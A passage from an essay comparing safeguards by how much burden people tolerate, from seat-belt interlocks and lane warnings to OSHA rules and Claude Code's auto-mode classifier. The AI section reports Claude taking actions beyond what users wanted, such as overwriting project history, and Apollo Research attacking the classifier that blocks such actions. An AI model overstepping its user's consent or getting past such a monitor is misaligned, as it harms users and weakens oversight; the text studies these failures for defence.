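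*The effects of persistent audible seat belt reminders and a speed-limiting interlock* (Kidd and Singer, 2019) directly compared reminders with interlocks in an American experiment. Kidd and Singer lent cars to 49 people who had recently received a seat belt ticket and admitted that they did not always buckle up. Each person drove two cars, each for a week. Kidd and Singer added data on 32 similar drivers from an earlier study and compared every system with a weak reminder that chimed three times for seven seconds.

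| System | What happened if the driver did not buckle up | Increase in belt use |
|---|---|---|
| Long reminder | The car chimed for about 100 seconds | 30% |
| Indefinite reminder | The car chimed until the driver buckled up | 34% |
| Speed-limiting interlock | The car would not go faster than 15 mph | 33% |
| Gearshift interlock | The driver could not put the car in gear | 16% (not significant) |

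The sample was too small to rank the first three systems. The 95% confidence interval for the indefinite reminder, for example, runs from about 13% to 60%. But the experiment gives no reason to think that an interlock works better than a persistent noise. More drivers got around the speed-limiting interlock than around the reminders, though 7 of the 33 drivers with long reminders got around those too.

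The interlock also made the more dangerous mistakes. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Belt reminders can be just as effective as interlocks* (2019), two drivers said the car suddenly slowed because it had mistaken groceries or other objects for an unbelted passenger. Two others thought a sudden slowdown had nearly caused a crash.

Drivers in the week-long trials found interlocks less acceptable than reminders. In a companion study, people who tried each system on a short drive found the two equally acceptable, but a short drive leaves little time for a false alarm to occur.

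Reminders still annoy people, which is partly why they work. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2025) reviewed the research for a new American rule and concluded that more annoying warnings generally raise belt use more. But not all of the annoyance is useful. One experiment that NHTSA cites found no difference in belt use between an indefinite chime that never paused and one that sounded only a fifth of the time. Reminders also spare people who are already belted, and anyone else can stop the noise in a second by buckling up.

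### What the law now requires

NHTSA at first proposed a chime that would start with the ignition and continue until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Carmakers objected that it would annoy people in parked cars, such as someone listening to the radio or running the air conditioning while an electric car charged.

NHTSA changed the design of seat-belt warnings in its final rule of January 2025. An unbelted driver or front passenger must hear a chime for at least 30 seconds after the car starts. Whenever the car is moving at 10 km/h (about 6 mph) or more, the chime must continue until the person buckles up. For the back seats, a display must show the driver how many or which belts are in use for at least 60 seconds, and an alarm must sound if someone unbuckles during the trip.

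Carmakers were to meet the front-seat requirements by September 2026 and the others a year later, but they told NHTSA they needed more time to redesign instrument panels and test software. In April 2026 the agency moved both deadlines to September 1, 2028, in an interim rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026). Until then, American law requires only the short driver reminder that dates from 1974.

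European law requires seat-belt reminders for more seats but allows a shorter alarm. All new cars sold since September 2021 must have reminders for every seat, though the front-seat alarm only has to sound for 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, gives points for an alarm that lasts about 90 seconds.

Carmakers have voluntarily gone beyond the law in most American cars. By the 2022 model year, about 93% had a front-seat alarm that lasted at least a minute and a half. IIHS credits its own safety ratings with getting carmakers to improve their reminders. These voluntary improvements probably explain most of the gap between two estimates of how many lives long reminders could save. Kidd and Singer calculated up to 1,489 a year, measured against the weak reminder. NHTSA, which counted only the gain over what new cars already had, expects the front-seat rule to save 22 a year.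 A rating gives carmakers a reason to add a safeguard without forcing anyone to buy it, so opponents have less to campaign against.

### Alarms that people leave on

Owners can switch off many of the newer safety devices in cars, so the share left on directly measures how well owners tolerate them. In 2023, researchers checked more than 2,000 cars brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., for service. Systems that warn drivers who drift out of their lane, or steer them back, were on in 87% of the cars, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). In a similar count eight years earlier, 51% were on.

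Carmakers had made the systems less irritating in the meantime. More of the systems now vibrated the seat or steering wheel instead of beeping, and nearly all could steer the car as well as warn the driver. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2025) reports that the share of systems left on ranged from 56% to 99% across the six manufacturers. The share was much lower for the two manufacturers that still relied on lights and beeps.

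Some of the increase in drivers leaving these systems on reflects the inconvenience of turning them off rather than acceptance. Carmakers had moved many of the controls from a button to a settings menu, and drivers left the systems with menu controls on more often. Leaving a system on also doesn't mean that it prevents crashes, and lane systems have had much less effect on insurance claims than automatic emergency braking.

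Speed warnings show how much the type of alert matters. Drivers had left visual warnings on in 71% of the cars, but audible warnings were on in only 14% of the cars that had them. Drivers who kept the sound on had more often set it to start well above the speed limit. IIHS suggests setting warnings to start at 5 or 10 mph over the limit by default, with a light first and a sound only if the driver doesn't slow down.

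The European Union made speed warnings compulsory on new types of car in 2022, before the warnings were reliable. The European Transport Safety Council's *Euro NCAP* says their effectiveness depends entirely on how well the car's maps and cameras identify the limit. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* describes "continual, annoying and sometimes unjustified bonging". In Australia, the motoring writer Ottley describes in *The most annoying thing about new cars!* a car that beeped to tell him he was mildly distracted. When he looked down to see what the beep meant, the car beeped again because he was now moderately distracted.

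An engineer at the carmaker Chery told Ottley that the company had at first asked suppliers only to meet the legal requirement, so nobody had checked whether drivers could tolerate the systems. A law that requires a device but sets no limit on how often it may be wrong encourages this neglect.

Euro NCAP changed its scoring for 2026 in response to such complaints. It announced that its testers would check speed-limit information on real roads for the first time and reward lane systems that steer smoothly (Euro NCAP, 2025). It still wants the systems to be hard to avoid, so a system that drivers can switch off with a single push of a button does not count as on by default. If the warnings remain inaccurate, drivers will resent that extra effort too. It is too early to know whether the new scores have led more drivers to leave the systems on.

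A randomized trial of smoke alarms provides better evidence. Ionization alarms, a common and cheap type, react quickly to flames but also to cooking. Photoelectric alarms, which detect light scattered by smoke, cause fewer false alarms in kitchens. Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008) installed one type or the other in 761 households in King County, Washington. Nine months later, 20% of the ionization alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric ones. Most of the failed alarms were missing, were disconnected or had no battery.

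Photoelectric alarms are usually slower than ionization alarms to detect fast, flaming fires but quicker to detect smoldering ones. If 95% of photoelectric alarms are working and only 80% of ionization alarms are, a working photoelectric alarm could give useful warning of 16% fewer fires than a working ionization alarm, and the two types would still protect as many homes. The trial was too small to show which type prevented more deaths or burns.

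Trying to cover everyone can also reduce protection. NHTSA's test for rear seat belt reminders uses a dummy the size of a six-year-old. IEE, a company that makes seat sensors, asked the agency to use a small adult instead, because sensors have trouble detecting children without producing false warnings. It argued that carmakers would leave the sensors out if the test were strict. It estimated that audible alarms for teenagers and adults would save 53 to 114 lives a year, depending on how many cars had them, while covering children aged 6 to 10 would save two. IEE would profit from selling more sensors, but its argument about carmakers' incentives does not depend on those estimates.

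NHTSA kept the child-sized dummy and explained how a carmaker could avoid the problem. A simple display can show the state of every belt, whoever is sitting there, without bothering people much. The carmaker can then add an audible alarm only for larger passengers, whom the sensor detects reliably.

### Fewer questions for people using AI agents

People also stop noticing warnings from AI coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for approval before it ran most commands or changed files. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

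Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people approve without reading. Comparing it with other decisions is more informative. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. Many had also stopped answering the requests: a quarter of sessions started with the prompts switched off.

To test people's attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Even so, the decline over the session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

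In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of Claude Code's requests for approval with a classifier. This "auto mode" lets routine actions go ahead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or likely to send data to outsiders. Testers and the classifier reviewed the same 1,053 commands. The classifier blocked 89% of them, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier let through.

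Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how an earlier version kept false positives low. Reading files and editing them within the project needed no check, because such edits are easy to undo. A fast first check covered all other actions and flagged any that were uncertain. A slower second check reasoned about only the flagged actions. The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, but the two together blocked 0.4%.

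This precision meant that the full system missed more dangerous actions. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the first check missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In those misses, the classifier usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks Claude to clean up a set of code changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

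A wrongly blocked action rarely interrupts the user, because Claude receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to do the job. The system requests human input only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This makes false positives much less disruptive, which matters as much as reducing their number.

Results from real use also favor auto mode, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and these figures cover only flagged sessions, so the difference may have other causes. Anthropic also gains commercially when people let its agents run for hours unattended.

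An outside test was much less favorable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. In many cases the agent had made a risky change by editing a file, and the classifier did not check file edits. Ambiguous cases are much harder than the clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so both results can be right. The test did not measure how many of the same actions a tired human would have approved.

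Auto mode therefore helps people who had stopped reading the requests, but it may be worse for the few who still read them carefully. Anthropic accepts this and still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Removing trivial rules

A regulator with many rules can try to save the important ones by deleting those that make it look foolish. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did this in 1978, when it revoked 928 rules under Eula Bingham, President Carter's appointee. It had adopted them in its first years, among thousands of existing industry standards, many of which were not written to be law. Employers and newspapers had ridiculed details such as a rule on the shape of toilet seats.

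The deletions reduced protection only slightly, because Bingham chose rules that did little for safety, and they let inspectors concentrate on serious hazards. But they probably did not protect the remaining rules. Within two years, Senator Richard Schweiker proposed exempting most workplaces from routine safety inspections. His bill failed, but Congress used a budget law to exempt small firms in less dangerous industries.

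By then, employers complained mainly about the cost of major rules, such as those on lead and cotton dust, and deleting the toilet seat rule did not reduce that cost. OSHA survived, but many other things affected its fate, including support from labor unions, so little of its survival can be credited to the deletions. Deleting silly rules deprives opponents of their funniest examples, which helps most when they have few other arguments.

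### Exemptions, trials and explanations

Exemptions make sense when a small group bears much of the burden and poses little of the risk. The Welsh exceptions for particular roads and Anthropic's programs for vetted security professionals and biologists both apply this idea.

An exemption needs a reliable way to tell who qualifies. Helmet laws that applied only to young riders lacked one, since the police could not easily judge a rider's age. Vetting AI users is more reliable but slow, and it favors people at established institutions over independent researchers or those in other countries. It also gives criminals a reason to steal vetted users' accounts.

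Testing a safeguard before making it compulsory can reveal problems while they are still easy to fix. The Transportation Research Board partly blames the public's disenchantment with the 1974 interlock on inadequate field trials. A useful trial has to include reluctant people and last long enough for them to get annoyed, and the tests in borrowed and rental cars did neither. Kidd and Singer's experiment included reluctant people by recruiting drivers with seat belt tickets, but it lasted only a week.

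A good trial of an AI filter also includes people trying to break it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier and told Anthropic which attacks had worked. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught. Retesting only the known attacks would not have shown whether the classifier had also improved against new ones.

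Trials delay the introduction of a safeguard. Carmakers told NHTSA that they typically need 24 to 36 months to test new software on one model. NHTSA expects reminders in the back seat to prevent 26 to 39 deaths a year, so each year of further testing has to improve the reminders enough to justify the wait.

Telling people when and why a safeguard acts helps them respond to it. Honda told NHTSA that most people don't know why their car chimes when they start it, and that many think it's a normal start-up sound. Honda was arguing for a later, less frequent alarm, but the confusion it described would help explain why the eight-second chime achieved so little. But a misleading explanation can be worse than none. NHTSA worried that if a sensor failed to detect a small child, the display would show the seat as empty and the driver would assume that everyone was belted.

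Explaining a safeguard does not remove the burden, and people who disagree with the reason may be no happier for hearing it. In the chatbot experiment by Zheng and colleagues, explained refusals scored only modestly better than blunt ones. Telling people about a safeguard can also help them get around it. Anthropic hid one of Fable 5's limits for that reason, but the outcry that followed suggests that secrecy can do more harm than good.

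### When a heavy burden is justified

One objection is that a designer can make almost any safeguard tolerable by weakening it. The eight-second chime and a chatbot's deliberately vague answers are examples. If a company measures only complaints, it will tend to choose safeguards like these.

A safeguard's total benefit is the number of people who keep using it multiplied by how much it helps each of them. Visual speed warnings were on in 71% of cars and audible ones in 14%. If those shares held everywhere, the audible warning would have to reduce speeding about five times as much per driver to do as much good overall. It might, because drivers easily miss a light on the dashboard. Neither the share of cars with a warning on nor a test in which drivers can't turn the sound off is enough to show which warning is better.

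When no tolerable design gives enough protection, a heavy burden is easier to defend if the harm is severe or irreversible. Auto mode applies this principle on a small scale by letting Claude edit project files freely but blocking it from permanently deleting data. Reserving the heavy burden for the worst cases also makes it work better, because a person who has to confirm one irreversible deletion a month will probably read the request, while someone who has to confirm 200 harmless commands a day will not.

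The case is stronger still when the harm falls on other people. Devices that keep a car from starting until the driver passes a breath test are at least as intrusive as the 1974 interlock, but courts and states impose them mainly on people convicted of drunk driving, who have already endangered others. The Transportation Research Board found that these devices can reduce drunk driving by offenders, but that the benefit had been limited because of their cost and because few offenders were willing to install them. By 2004 several states had begun requiring them for a restricted license. Helmet laws are harder to defend on this ground because helmets mainly protect the rider.

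Anyone imposing a heavy burden also needs proof that nothing milder works. NHTSA had some proof in 1973, because the existing buzzer had failed. Long reminders can now work as well as an interlock, but they might not have then, when belts were less comfortable and few people habitually wore them.

The answer can therefore change as technology and habits change. Fable 5's first biology filter was easier to justify in June 2026 than it would have been in August, by which time Anthropic had a more precise alternative.

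Whoever imposes a heavy safeguard has to keep looking for a lighter one and remain free to adopt it. In 1974 Congress limited how long seat-belt buzzers could sound, which took that freedom away from NHTSA. The agency could not require a longer reminder until 2012, twelve years after Ford had started selling one.
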